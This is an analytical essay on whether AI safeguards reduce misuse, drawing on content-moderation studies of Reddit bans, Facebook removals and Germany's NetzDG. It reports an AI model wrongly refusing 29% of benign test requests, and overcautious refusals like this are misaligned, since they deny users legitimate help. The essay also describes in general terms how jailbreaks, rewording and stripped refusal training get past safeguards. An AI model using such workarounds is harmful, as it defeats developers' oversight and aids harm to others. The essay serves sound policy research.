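# How well safeguards reduce misuse of generative AI, and what content moderation can tell us

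## How a safeguard can be said to reduce misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of a generative AI model to cause harm or prepare for it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses a similar definition, which excludes accidents and incompetent use. A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop a model from helping with misuse.

AI developers mostly report how well their safeguards work by counting refused requests, failed attacks or closed accounts. These counts don't measure how much the safeguards reduce harm. Social media companies have been publishing similar figures on content moderation (removing, labelling, demoting or blocking posts and accounts) for longer. Outside researchers have also been able to track what some of the affected users did next, for example after Reddit banned hateful communities. Content moderation is therefore an obvious place to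 look for evidence about AI safeguards, provided the two work alike in the relevant ways.

### The main safeguards

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers further train a model that has already learned from a large body of text, using examples of requests it should decline and ratings of its answers by people or another AI model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges in its report on such measures that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying abilities in place. A user can sometimes still get the answer by rewording a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. An input that gets past the safeguards in this way is called a jailbreak.

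An input filter checks the request to a model, an output filter checks the model's answer, and either can block what it checks. Most filters rely on a classifier, a program that sorts material into harmful and harmless. Two numbers describe how good a classifier is: its recall, the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. Making the classifier stricter usually raises both.

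Monitoring covers a user's behaviour over time as well as single messages, sometimes with human reviewers supporting the software. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* gives the example of a user whose requests the input filter keeps blocking. That user may get a warning, reduced access or an account ban. With access limits, a developer decides beforehand who may use a model or its riskier abilities. The developer might check identities, release a new model to a small group first, or keep a less restricted version for verified researchers. Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

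Developers usually combine several of these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes progress with such combinations but notes that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Most of these safeguards also require the developer to run the model and see its inputs and outputs, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could switch off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code, and Clifford cites a study that undid the refusal training of several Llama models, Meta's open-weight family, for under $200.

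*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes the main tools of content moderation. To detect known images of child sexual abuse, platforms compare a digital fingerprint of each upload with a shared database. Hate speech is too varied for fingerprints, so platforms depend on classifiers and user reports. Companies call the teams that run these systems "trust and safety". These teams can leave a post up, take it down, or leave it up but stop recommending it.

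### The chain from intention to harm

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages that they call the Misuse Chain: someone acquires the capabilities, uses them and causes harm, and then society responds. AI is only one of the capabilities. A person with a design for a toxin still needs the ingredients and a way to make it. Each published figure covers one link in the chain, so the figures are easier to interpret if the early part is divided into smaller steps. A person asks a model for harmful help, and the model either refuses or gives an answer, which may or may not be usable. A person who gets nothing usable tries elsewhere or gives up. Finally, the person causes harm or fails.

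| Link | Figures that cover it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A person asks | Prevalence: the share of all requests that are harmful, estimated from a random sample | What the person would have done with an answer |
| The model refuses or answers | Refusal rates; attack success rate, the share of test attacks that obtain a harmful answer | Whether the answers were of any use |
| The answer helps or does not | Uplift: the improvement in what a person can do with the model over what they can do without it | Whether anyone outside the experiment would try |
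| A blocked person goes elsewhere or gives up | Counts of users who reappear on other services | Moves to places that nobody watches |
| The person causes harm or fails | Crime records, reports from victims | How much of any change the safeguard caused |

A well-known figure from 2023 belongs in the second row. OpenAI said when it introduced GPT-4 that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content "on our internal evaluations". The company had sent both models forbidden requests as a test, with no intent to cause harm, and compared how often each one answered.

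The 82% fall in bad answers is relative, so it could mean a drop from 50 in 100 to 9, or from 5 to fewer than 1. The figure compares GPT-4 with an older model that OpenAI had also trained to refuse, so it does not measure the difference between having safeguards and having none. GPT-4 was also more capable, and a bad answer that got past its safeguards was probably more useful to the person who received it.

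Two later accounts of the 82% reduction leave out that it was measured in internal evaluations. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* repeats the figure in a sentence that also mentions the company's monitoring for abuse. Clifford, writing for policymakers, says OpenAI successfully reduced rule-breaking responses by 82%, though he adds that users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release. Each wording is defensible, but a reader who sees only the later ones could easily mistake a test result for a fall in misuse.

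OpenAI's later figures cover the same link in more detail. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model avoided unsafe answers to 99% of requests in a standard test set and 85% in a harder one. The earlier GPT-4o scored within two points of GPT-4.5 on both sets. GPT-4.5 made the opposite error more often, wrongly refusing 29% of the requests in the standard test that it should have answered. Anderljung and Hazell call this tension between stopping misuse and hindering legitimate use the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

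### Blocked users and where they go

The effect of a safeguard is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The latter, called the counterfactual, is unobserved. A developer can learn little about it from its own records, because they don't cover what users do after they leave.

Suppose 1,000 people want the same kind of harmful help, and a model without safeguards would give it to all of them. Safeguards block 900 of them. Of those, 450 give up and 450 get equal help elsewhere, for instance from another company's model. Including the 100 people the model still helped, 550 people now have the help, so misuse has fallen by 45%. The developer can truthfully report a 90% reduction on its own service.

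The move of blocked users to another service, model or method is displacement. If *b* is the share of people whom the model blocks and *d* the share of blocked people who get equal help elsewhere, then

reduction in misuse = *b* × (1 − *d*)

and in the example 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. The formula has a practical consequence. If the developer improves its filters until they block 99%, and half of the blocked users still find help elsewhere, the reduction rises only from 45% to 49.5%. If the filters stay as they were and the share who find help elsewhere drops from a half to a quarter, the reduction rises to 67.5%. Yet *b* is the number that developers test and publish, and *d* is the one that they can hardly see.

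Harm won't necessarily fall by 45% either. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 would carry out their plan if they had help. If those 20 were spread evenly through the group, the safeguards would keep help from nine of them. But determined people are probably better at rewording requests and finding other sources. If 16 of the 20 are among the 550 who still get help, the safeguards stop four, and harm falls by 20%. The example can also understate the reduction in harm. It treats help from elsewhere as equal, but that help is often worse. Some people also never ask because they expect a refusal or fear a ban, and counts of blocked requests don't include them.

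A safeguard's effect depends a good deal on the user's skill. The blog Educated Guesswork rates guardrails as modestly effective on models that a company hosts, but considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users because they can turn to open models. Novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field in which they try to cause harm, may be unable to do so. If so, *d* is lower for novices than for experts, and the same safeguard is more effective against them. This is a reasonable guess, but *d* needs to be measured, and the guess could become less plausible as open models become easier to use.

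### The case for borrowing from content moderation

Much of the case for comparing safeguards with content moderation comes from people who have worked in both fields. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, argued in *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (2024) that the methods for controlling models have "shared DNA" with content moderation. Refusal training requires someone to sort examples into good and bad, as a moderator does, and the other controls apply moderation techniques to the prompt and the output. The mistakes are also similar. Facebook struggled to distinguish breastfeeding photographs from other nudity, and ChatGPT at its launch would not give facts about sharks because OpenAI had trained it to avoid violence.

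Content moderation and work on AI safeguards also overlap in staff. Kelley and colleagues, most of them at Google, observe that many trust and safety roles resemble jobs in responsible AI. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, notes that OpenAI hired trust and safety experts to attack ChatGPT before its release. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* adds that the classifiers that keep toxic material out of AI models learn from examples that people have labelled by hand, as the platforms' classifiers did.

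Content moderation also offers years of experience and data. Gahntz (2023), of the Mozilla Foundation, wrote in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* that AI developers need not start from nothing. He pointed to the transparency reports that platforms publish and to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers. Carozza and Nossel (2025), members of the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, make a similar case in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. In their view, experience has gradually shown that moderation can slow dangers without closing down debate, but they give no measurements.

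So content moderation and AI safeguards use related tools and skills, but they may not get similar results, since the same tool can have a different effect on people who want something different from it. Content moderation's record is also not especially good. Willner himself thinks moderation works badly. When he and his colleagues asked 12 Facebook employees with a year's experience to decide separately which images to report as child sexual abuse, the 12 agreed about 40% of the time.

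### The case against

Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, written by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, describes AI safety work as fifteen years of moderation disputes arriving at once. It also points out that chatbot developers have less behavioural evidence than platforms, which learned to rely on behaviour more than on content. A platform's misinformation classifier, for example, might make little use of a post's content and rely on how fast and in what pattern people reshared it. A chatbot conversation involves only one person and no resharing. Developers can still compare accounts, but they mostly have to rely on the words, which platforms had found to be the easiest signal to game.

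Even the classifiers transfer imperfectly, at least from AI safety to content moderation, the direction researchers have tried most recently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested two AI safety classifiers on posts under the rules of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, did worse than the general model Meta built it from. Shieldstral, which can take new rules as instructions, caught most of the harmful posts but flagged too many harmless ones.

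Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which is that a model lacks the context to judge whether a request is misuse. The text of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a password, may differ little from an ordinary notice from a bank. They would put the defences where attackers use the output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. On this view, the long record of online defence is good evidence for scanners and platform moderation but weak evidence for refusals. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some interventions do make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting.

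The disagreement is smaller when it concerns a particular harm. Email providers already scan for phishing, whether a person or a model wrote it, but dangerous biology has fewer such checkpoints. Anderljung and Hazell prefer later, more targeted interventions where these suffice, and accept restrictions on the model where the harm is severe and the later defences are weak. Moderation provides the most evidence about the harms for which their rule gives the least reason to restrict the model.

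### When a result carries over

We can learn something about a model from a finding about a platform if intention leads to harm through the same steps in both. Five conditions follow from this.

Findings from content moderation apply to generative AI only where harm comes about in the same way. A hateful post does harm by reaching an audience, so a platform that removes it or shows it to fewer people directly reduces that harm. Propaganda written with a model also has to reach readers and, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, it needs social media accounts that look authentic, which platforms can block. A person who asks a model how to make a poison needs no audience, so the findings are far less relevant to that kind of misuse.

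Harm must also depend on volume in a similar way. If a platform removes nine-tenths of its spam, users see roughly nine-tenths less of it. With a weapon the worry is a single success. If *n* people have the help and each has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a safeguard cuts the number of people attempting misuse, *n*, from 1,000 to 100, and each has a probability *p* of succeeding. If *p* is one in 100, the chance of at least one success falls from near certainty to 63%, which is still high. If *p* is one in 10,000, it falls from 9.5% to 1.0%, almost in proportion to the cut in *n*. Large percentage cuts can therefore be worth having against rare disasters, provided that each remaining person is very unlikely to succeed. The calculation fails if the remaining 100 include the few people skilled enough to have a much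 higher chance.

Displacement requires substitutes that are about as good and as easy to find. A user banned from a platform can open an account elsewhere in minutes but loses their audience, which was much of the reason to post. Instructions are just as useful when they come from a different model. Open-weight models widen this difference. *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, a research group that works on such models, argues that refusals and filters can plausibly work only when users go through an interface that the developer monitors. A moderation study that finds little displacement is therefore weak evidence that blocked AI users won't switch to another model.

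A safeguard must also hold up against repeated attempts. Someone who gets an answer from a model keeps it, so one success is enough, whereas someone who reposts a banned video has to keep succeeding because each removal ends the exposure. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and a user makes ten independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. With a filter that stops 99%, it is just under 10%. Real attempts are not independent, since ten rewordings of one question may all fail for the same reason, while a jailbreak that has worked once may well work again. Either way, the block rate for a single message is a poor measure of how well a filter stops a persistent user. Account bans can help by limiting the number of tries, as long as opening a new account takes some effort.

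Finally, somebody has to be able to observe the outcome. Many posts are public, so researchers can sample and count them before and after a rule change. Conversations with a model are private, and the developer cannot see what the user does afterwards. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how moderation performs for users of 14 generative AI tools, using the companies' policies and discussions on Reddit. In the discussions, they found malicious requests widely blocked and many users frustrated by moderation mistakes. Using Reddit was a sensible response to the lack of data, but people whom a model has stopped from planning a crime are unlikely to describe it there. Gahntz's proposal that developers report how often they reject prompts, and why, would add data about refusals but not about what happens after them.

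The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, says their overall effectiveness is uncertain because there are few shared ways to measure how they perform in the real world. Better measurement may not be enough for the gravest harms. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates severe risks from most others because developers cannot wait to see them happen before deciding what to do. A platform can try a rule, count the bad posts and adjust, but a year without a biological attack could mean that safeguards stopped ten people or that nobody tried.

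## Reddit's bans of hateful communities

Reddit is a discussion site made up of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators. The company rarely intervened in them until 2015, when it adopted a policy against harassment. That June it banned r/fatpeoplehate, which had over 150,000 subscribers and was devoted to ridiculing photographs of overweight people. In August it banned r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000 subscribers.

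On 29 June 2020 Reddit went much further and banned about 2,000 subreddits at once, which researchers call the Great Ban. A new rule against promoting hatred based on identity or vulnerability brought Reddit's policy closer to those of other large platforms, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies*. The best-known subreddit banned was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Reddit said it banned the forum because it hosted more rule-breaking content than average, antagonised other communities and had uncooperative moderators (Vanian, 2020).

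These bans closed forums but left the members' accounts open, so researchers could see what the same people posted elsewhere on Reddit before and after. In August 2020 Reddit announced that 18% fewer users were posting hateful content than in the two weeks before the ban. Social Media Today quoted this figure but also described it as an 18% fall in hateful comments, which doesn't follow, since a few users can write most of the comments. The figure also only compares before with after. The two weeks before the ban were in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and some of the anger might have faded without any ban.

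### Difference-in-differences

Researchers try to separate a ban's effect from other changes at the time by comparing the users it affected with a group it did not. For example, if members of a banned forum went from 10 hateful words in every 10,000 before the ban to 4 after it, researchers would compare that drop with the change among similar users of other forums, say from 5 to 4.

| | Before | After | Change |
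|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the banned forum | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Comparison users | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The comparison users' hateful words fell by 1 with no ban. If the members would have changed by the same amount, they would have ended up at 9. They ended up at 4, so the estimated effect of the ban is −5. In general,

effect = (members after − members before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

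which is why the method has the name difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different levels, because only the changes enter the formula.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. If the members were already tiring of the forum and would have dropped by 3 anyway, the true effect is −3 and the estimate of −5 is too large. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the ban, but they can't observe how the members would have behaved afterwards without it. The method also assumes that the ban didn't affect the comparison group. If users of similar forums became more careful because they feared a ban of their own, the formula subtracts their improvement too and understates the ban's effect.

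### The bans of 2015

In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues studied everyone who had posted at least five times in r/fatpeoplehate (22,211 users) or r/CoonTown (3,347). They matched each of these users with someone who had a similar account age, number of posts and score from other users' votes, chosen from the 200 other subreddits where these users were most likely to post.

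To measure hate speech, the researchers used a program to pick out the 100 terms most distinctive of each banned forum. Human raters then kept only the terms that Reddit users mostly use hatefully, which left 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown.

After the ban, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their counterparts. The gap was smaller for r/CoonTown, 19% compared with 16%, although its members were also more likely to delete their accounts. Among those who stayed, the gap in hate-word use between members and counterparts shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. The paper summarises this as a fall of at least 80%. With the longer, unfiltered word lists, the gap shrank by 82% for r/fatpeoplehate but only 59% for r/CoonTown, so the summary is true of r/CoonTown only with the filtered list.

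*The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018), a separate study of r/fatpeoplehate, found that the subreddit's users commented less after the ban. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also saw a fall in posting, but users in the comparison group cut their posting just as much, so the ban may not have caused the fall. In July 2015, moderators shut more than 2,000 subreddits to protest Reddit's dismissal of a popular employee, which probably reduced activity across the site.

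Members moved to other subreddits, but the researchers found no significant increase in hate speech there, either from the newcomers or from existing members. Copycat forums such as r/fatpeoplehate2 appeared within days, but Reddit closed them or they died out.

Word lists miss hatred expressed in other words, including any new slang that members adopted to avoid attention. Part of the 81% and 91% falls also came from closing the forums where the listed words were normal, because the study counted everything the users posted on Reddit, including their posts in those forums before the ban. That is still a real reduction for Reddit, but it is weaker evidence of how the same people behaved around others.

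### The Great Ban of 2020

Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) address that narrower question in the main study of the Great Ban, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*. They compared what 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular banned subreddits wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before the ban and the seven months after. The comparison group was about 17,000 users of three large general forums, r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. A program scored each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, a measure of rudeness and abuse more than of hatred.

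Of the members who had also posted elsewhere on Reddit, 15.6% wrote nothing after the ban, versus about 2% of the comparison group. Those who left had a higher average toxicity score before the ban (0.167) than those who stayed (0.147).

The average for users who stayed fell from 0.147 to 0.141, while the comparison group's fell from 0.120 to 0.119. These rounded averages give a fall of 0.005 relative to the comparison group. The study reports 0.006, presumably from unrounded figures, and this is its headline fall of 4.1%. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used medians without a comparison group and found a fall of 6.6%.

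A ban in 2015 cut hate words by 80% or more, and a ban in 2020 cut toxicity by 4.1%, but the effects of the two bans differed less than these figures do. The 4.1% leaves out the content that disappeared with the forums and what the more toxic users who left would have written. It is also an average over all of a person's comments, most of which were presumably harmless both before and after the ban.

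About 5% of those who stayed became markedly more toxic, with their toxicity scores rising by more than 0.1. The study calls this an increase of over 70%, a figure that comes from dividing 0.1 by 0.141, the whole group's average after the ban. A user who went from 0.30 to 0.41 would be in this 5% with a rise of only 37%. Some people's scores also jump without a ban, but large jumps were much rarer in the comparison group. Few of those who became more toxic also posted more, which limited the damage. Only 16% of all those who stayed increased both their toxicity and their activity.

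The study's weak point is its comparison group. r/AskReddit users differ from members of a banned political forum, and the protests, pandemic and US election of 2020 may have affected the two groups differently. Cima and colleagues found that toxicity in both groups had moved in parallel before the ban, but they acknowledge that the match is only approximate.

The dates also complicate the comparison, because Reddit had stopped most members from posting in r/The_Donald in February 2020, four months before the ban. For those users, the "before" period already includes some of the effect. More than half of the users in the sample came from the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. The sample still covers more subreddits than most research on Reddit's bans, which, as *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) points out, had usually examined one or two, often chosen because they were notorious.

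### Where the users went

Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate also appeared on Voat, a similar site with looser rules. They concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem" and had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two Reddit communities that set up their own websites. Members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, moved to thedonald.win after Reddit restricted the forum in February 2020. Members of r/Incels, a forum of men who blame women and their own looks for their lack of a partner, moved to incels.co after Reddit banned it in November 2017. For each community, the researchers fitted one trend line to daily activity in the 120 days before the move and another to the 120 days after,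 then measured the gap between the lines at the date of the move. Relative to the average before the move, daily posts dropped by 55% for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels.

These drops are measured from where the trend had got to, and r/Incels had been growing fast. The study's raw totals look rather different.

| | Reddit, 120 days before | New site, 120 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters: people posting | 80,002 | 38,510 |
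| Trump supporters: posts | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| Incels: people posting | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Incels: posts | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The new incel site had an eighth as many people as the subreddit, but they wrote more than the whole subreddit had. In the formula for the reduction in misuse, *d* is the share of blocked people who find an equal substitute. The number of people suggests a low *d*, but the number of posts suggests that almost all the activity moved. Neither count is exact, because some people on the new sites had never posted on Reddit.

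The people who moved were heavy users. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues identified some of them by their usernames and found that they had written an average of 127 posts each on r/The_Donald, compared with 37 for all users. Most of them posted less after moving, so the ban does not seem to have made a dedicated core of users more active.

Their tone is harder to judge. When the Trump supporters wrote about favourite targets such as Democrats and leftists, the share of toxic posts rose by 42%. But they also used the words for those targets 44% less often, so the number of toxic posts about them may not have risen. The incels showed no significant change in toxicity.

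How many people move also depends on the alternatives available to them. The 2015 bans sent so many users to Voat that its servers crashed, according to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025). Voat was then small and had no active community for them to join. When Reddit banned forums for the QAnon conspiracy theory in 2018, their members found several QAnon groups already on Voat. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) notes that some later moved from Voat to another site, Poal. An estimate of *d* can therefore go out of date as the alternatives improve.

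Activity moved almost entirely to other sites when those sites were nearly the same as the original. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* reports that Parler's users became more active on other fringe networks, and that their total activity on fringe networks did not fall significantly. The study measured passive use rather than posting, and it warns that counting posts on one or two sites tends to miss much of the movement.

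### Hostility that came back

Some members of the banned forums joined a fringe site and kept using Reddit. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo, Verginer and colleagues, 2022) identified 1,478 of them from r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a forum hostile to transgender women. The study paired each with a member of the same forum who had behaved similarly before the ban but apparently stayed only on Reddit.

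Over the next 18 weeks, the r/The_Donald members who used both sites became 23% more toxic on Reddit than their counterparts. The difference was 41% for r/GenderCritical and 20% for r/Incels. For r/The_Donald, it grew by about 2% a week.

Russo and colleagues conclude that the fringe sites made people more hostile. The timing supports this, since most of these users first posted on the new site between weeks 8 and 12, and the gap began to grow faster at about that point. But the people angriest about the ban may have been more likely both to join the new site and to lash out on Reddit. Matching people on their behaviour before the ban can't rule that out, because the anger came afterwards.

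Russo and colleagues found that toxicity rose after the bans in both groups they studied, whereas Cima and colleagues found a small fall. Differences in the samples may explain much of this gap. Cima and colleagues followed regular members in general, while Russo and colleagues followed people who joined a fringe site and a second group chosen for its similarity to the first.

### Audiences and attention

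Research on other platforms has looked at the audiences of banned users. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Both worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and could see what users viewed as well as what they wrote. They followed 26,359 people who had seen or responded to the removed members' posts, and compared each audience with those of organisations that Facebook had not yet disrupted. The timing of a removal depended on when investigators had enough evidence, not on how the audience behaved. It is therefore more plausible than in the Reddit studies that the groups being compared would have changed in parallel without the removals.

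Before the removals, people in these audiences viewed an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. Afterwards they viewed nearly half an item less, a fall of about a tenth. They also saw less hateful content from people other than the removed members. At first, the quarter who had viewed the most posts from the organisation viewed and posted more hateful material, but within two months they too had fallen below their earlier level.

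Thomas and Wahedi could not observe activity on other platforms. They argue that the early backlash suggests the closest followers had nowhere else to go, because otherwise they would have left Facebook immediately. They may be right, but the Reddit evidence shows that people can be active on more than one platform at the same time.

One way around this gap is to measure attention across the whole web. In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) examined 165 bans of 101 public figures by various platforms. They measured attention by Google searches for each person and visits to the person's Wikipedia page, and compared people already banned with those banned later. Twelve months after a ban, searches were down by an estimated 63% and page visits by 43%. The effect was less than half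 as large for the third of influencers who had received the most attention before being banned.

These measures pick up interest in a person wherever that person now posts, so displacement should affect them less than it affects counts on one platform. But they work best for the casual public, because a committed fan who has subscribed to an influencer's new channel has little reason to search for the influencer's name.

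### From forums to chatbots

The evidence from these bans largely fails the first of the five conditions for applying a finding to AI models, which is that harm must come about in the same way. The bans worked partly by breaking up an audience. Members of r/fatpeoplehate wrote for one another, and a hate organisation on Facebook needs to recruit followers, but a person alone with a chatbot doesn't need an audience.

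The bans were also easier to enforce because the communities needed an audience. A banned community that wants to regroup has to tell its members where to go, and Reddit's staff can read the announcement too. By August 2020 Reddit had closed nearly 7,000 subreddits under its new rules, including some that users had set up to evade the ban. By contrast, a person can return to a chatbot under a new account, or download an open-weight model, without telling anyone.

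Voat was a poor replacement for Reddit in 2015 because few people used it, but a small user base would not matter to someone switching to a second chatbot. Parler's users, who could choose from several similar networks, may be a closer parallel to chatbot users. The fall of about a tenth in views of hateful content on Facebook is worthwhile because the harm depends on how much of it people see, unlike the harm from a weapon. Researchers could follow individual users to other sites only because some had kept their old usernames. These studies measured online behaviour, not offline harm.

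The bans had the most effect on people with a weak attachment to the community, while heavy users were more likely to follow it elsewhere. AI safeguards may likewise deter merely curious people more than determined ones. This doesn't mean they would stop novices, since someone can be determined without being skilled. Moving to thedonald.win, for example, took no expertise because moderators had pinned a link to it at the top of the old forum.

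## Germany's online hate law and hate crime offline

The studies of Reddit's bans measured what people wrote, not whether anyone was safer. Research on Germany looks at violence offline. In 2017 the country required large platforms to remove illegal hate speech, while police and charities were recording attacks on refugees town by town.

More than 1.3 million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them rose sharply. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, first tried a voluntary agreement with Facebook, Google and Twitter. He then decided the companies were not taking users' complaints seriously and proposed a law with fines.

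### What the law required

The Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017), called the NetzDG after its German name, took effect on 1 October 2017 and gave companies three months to set up complaint procedures. It covered commercial social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany and relied on offences already in the Criminal Code, such as incitement to hatred, insult and threats. After receiving a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove or block a manifestly unlawful post. It generally had seven days for other unlawful posts, or longer if the decision depended on disputed facts. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months.

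The Act sets a maximum fine of €5 million, which other German rules allow the authorities to multiply by ten, as the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2017) explains. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), only a systematic failure to remove content could lead to a fine, not a single bad decision. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints, not for leaving posts up.

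The European Union's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the NetzDG. HateAid, a German charity that supports victims of online abuse, welcomed the new law's coverage of small platforms but regretted the loss of the explicit 24-hour deadline (*Mixed feelings*, 2024). The new law focuses less on removing individual comments and more on the risks a platform creates as a whole. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the law firm CMS's *DSA News Hub*. The Federal Office of Justice, which used to enforce the whole NetzDG, says its remaining task is to check that networks name someone in Germany to receive legal documents.

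### Less hate on Twitter

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, first asked whether the law changed what people posted. They collected German tweets containing the word for "refugee" and used a program to score each tweet for toxicity. Among users whose tweets had been the most toxic before the law, toxicity fell by 19% relative to other users. Among followers of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, it fell by 5%.

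The 5% figure is more reliable because people chosen for being unusually toxic in one period tend to look milder in the next, with or without a law, whereas following a party is a more stable trait. Both figures come from tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them, so they combine the effects of Twitter's deletions with changes in what users wrote. Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, also found less hate in German tweets about migration after the law. The volume of hateful tweets fell by about 2.5% relative to Austria, where the law did not apply.

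### Comparing towns by exposure

The law applied to all of Germany at once, so no unaffected towns could serve as a comparison group. Jiménez Durán and colleagues instead compared towns where more people had been reading online hate with towns where fewer had. If online hate contributes to attacks, removing it should prevent more attacks in the towns with more readers. This is difference-in-differences with degrees of exposure in place of two separate groups.

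The researchers measured each town's exposure by its number of AfD Facebook followers per head, using 34,389 people who had interacted with the party's page and whose home towns they could identify. Towns averaged three followers per 10,000 inhabitants, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much towns typically differ from the average) of about two.

The researchers measured hate crime using 10,080 anti-refugee incidents between January 2016 and December 2019, collected by two charities, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl. About three-quarters came from police data that the authorities had released in answer to parliamentary questions. Most of the incidents (7,814) were damage to refugee housing or similar offences, and 1,693 were assaults. The researchers counted the incidents per quarter in each of 4,466 municipalities.

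These counts have an advantage over every measure in the Reddit studies because they would still include an attack if people banned from Facebook used a messaging app to organise it. This matters because the law did not cover smaller networks, gaming platforms or private messaging, according to a Council of Europe study. The estimate therefore accounts for people moving to other platforms, without researchers having to follow individual users from site to site.

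### What the estimate means for a town

The study's main result is that anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure, which probably understates the effect. The figure comes from a version of the analysis that replaces the number of incidents with its inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works for zero. When the numbers are large, a drop of 0.01 on this scale is a drop of about 1%. Near zero, however, the scale behaves almost like a plain count, and most towns had no incidents in most quarters. The estimated drop of 0.009 is therefore roughly 0.009 of an incident, which is far more than 1% of the very small average number of incidents.

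An appendix to the study repeats the analysis with plain counts.

| Measure of incidents per town and quarter | Average before the law | Estimated change per standard deviation | 95% range | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | 0.12 | −0.009 | −0.013 to −0.005 | about −8% |
| Plain count | 0.19 | −0.022 | −0.032 to −0.012 | about −12% |

An average of 0.19 incidents a quarter is about three every four years. For two similar towns of 10,000 people, one with three AfD followers and the other with five, the estimate implies that quarterly incidents fell by 0.022 more after the law in the town with five. That difference is one incident every 11 years, with a 95% range from one every 8 years to one every 20.

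The effect would be too small to notice in any single town. More than half of the municipalities had no incidents in the four years, while one had 115 in a single quarter. Across thousands of towns, the effect could still add up to many attacks. But the comparison can't give a national total, because it measures only differences between towns and misses anything the law changed equally everywhere.

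### Was it the law?

AfD followers were not randomly distributed across towns. The 25% of towns with the most followers per head averaged 0.33 incidents per quarter, eight times as many as the 25% with the fewest. Difference-in-differences can handle different starting levels, but a general decline can bias its results. The study's averages imply that incidents fell from 0.19 per town per quarter before the law to about 0.10 afterwards. If they had halved everywhere for some unrelated reason, the towns with the most followers would have had the largest drop in the number of incidents because they started with the most, and the difference would have appeared to be an effect of the law.

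Jiménez Durán and colleagues have a fairly good answer. Attacks had also dropped steeply after a peak in early 2016, but the gap between more and less exposed towns narrowed only from the last quarter of 2017. The estimate did not change when they left out the peak or allowed for different trends in each federal state, and it changed little when they allowed for 19 further characteristics of the towns, including the number of refugees.

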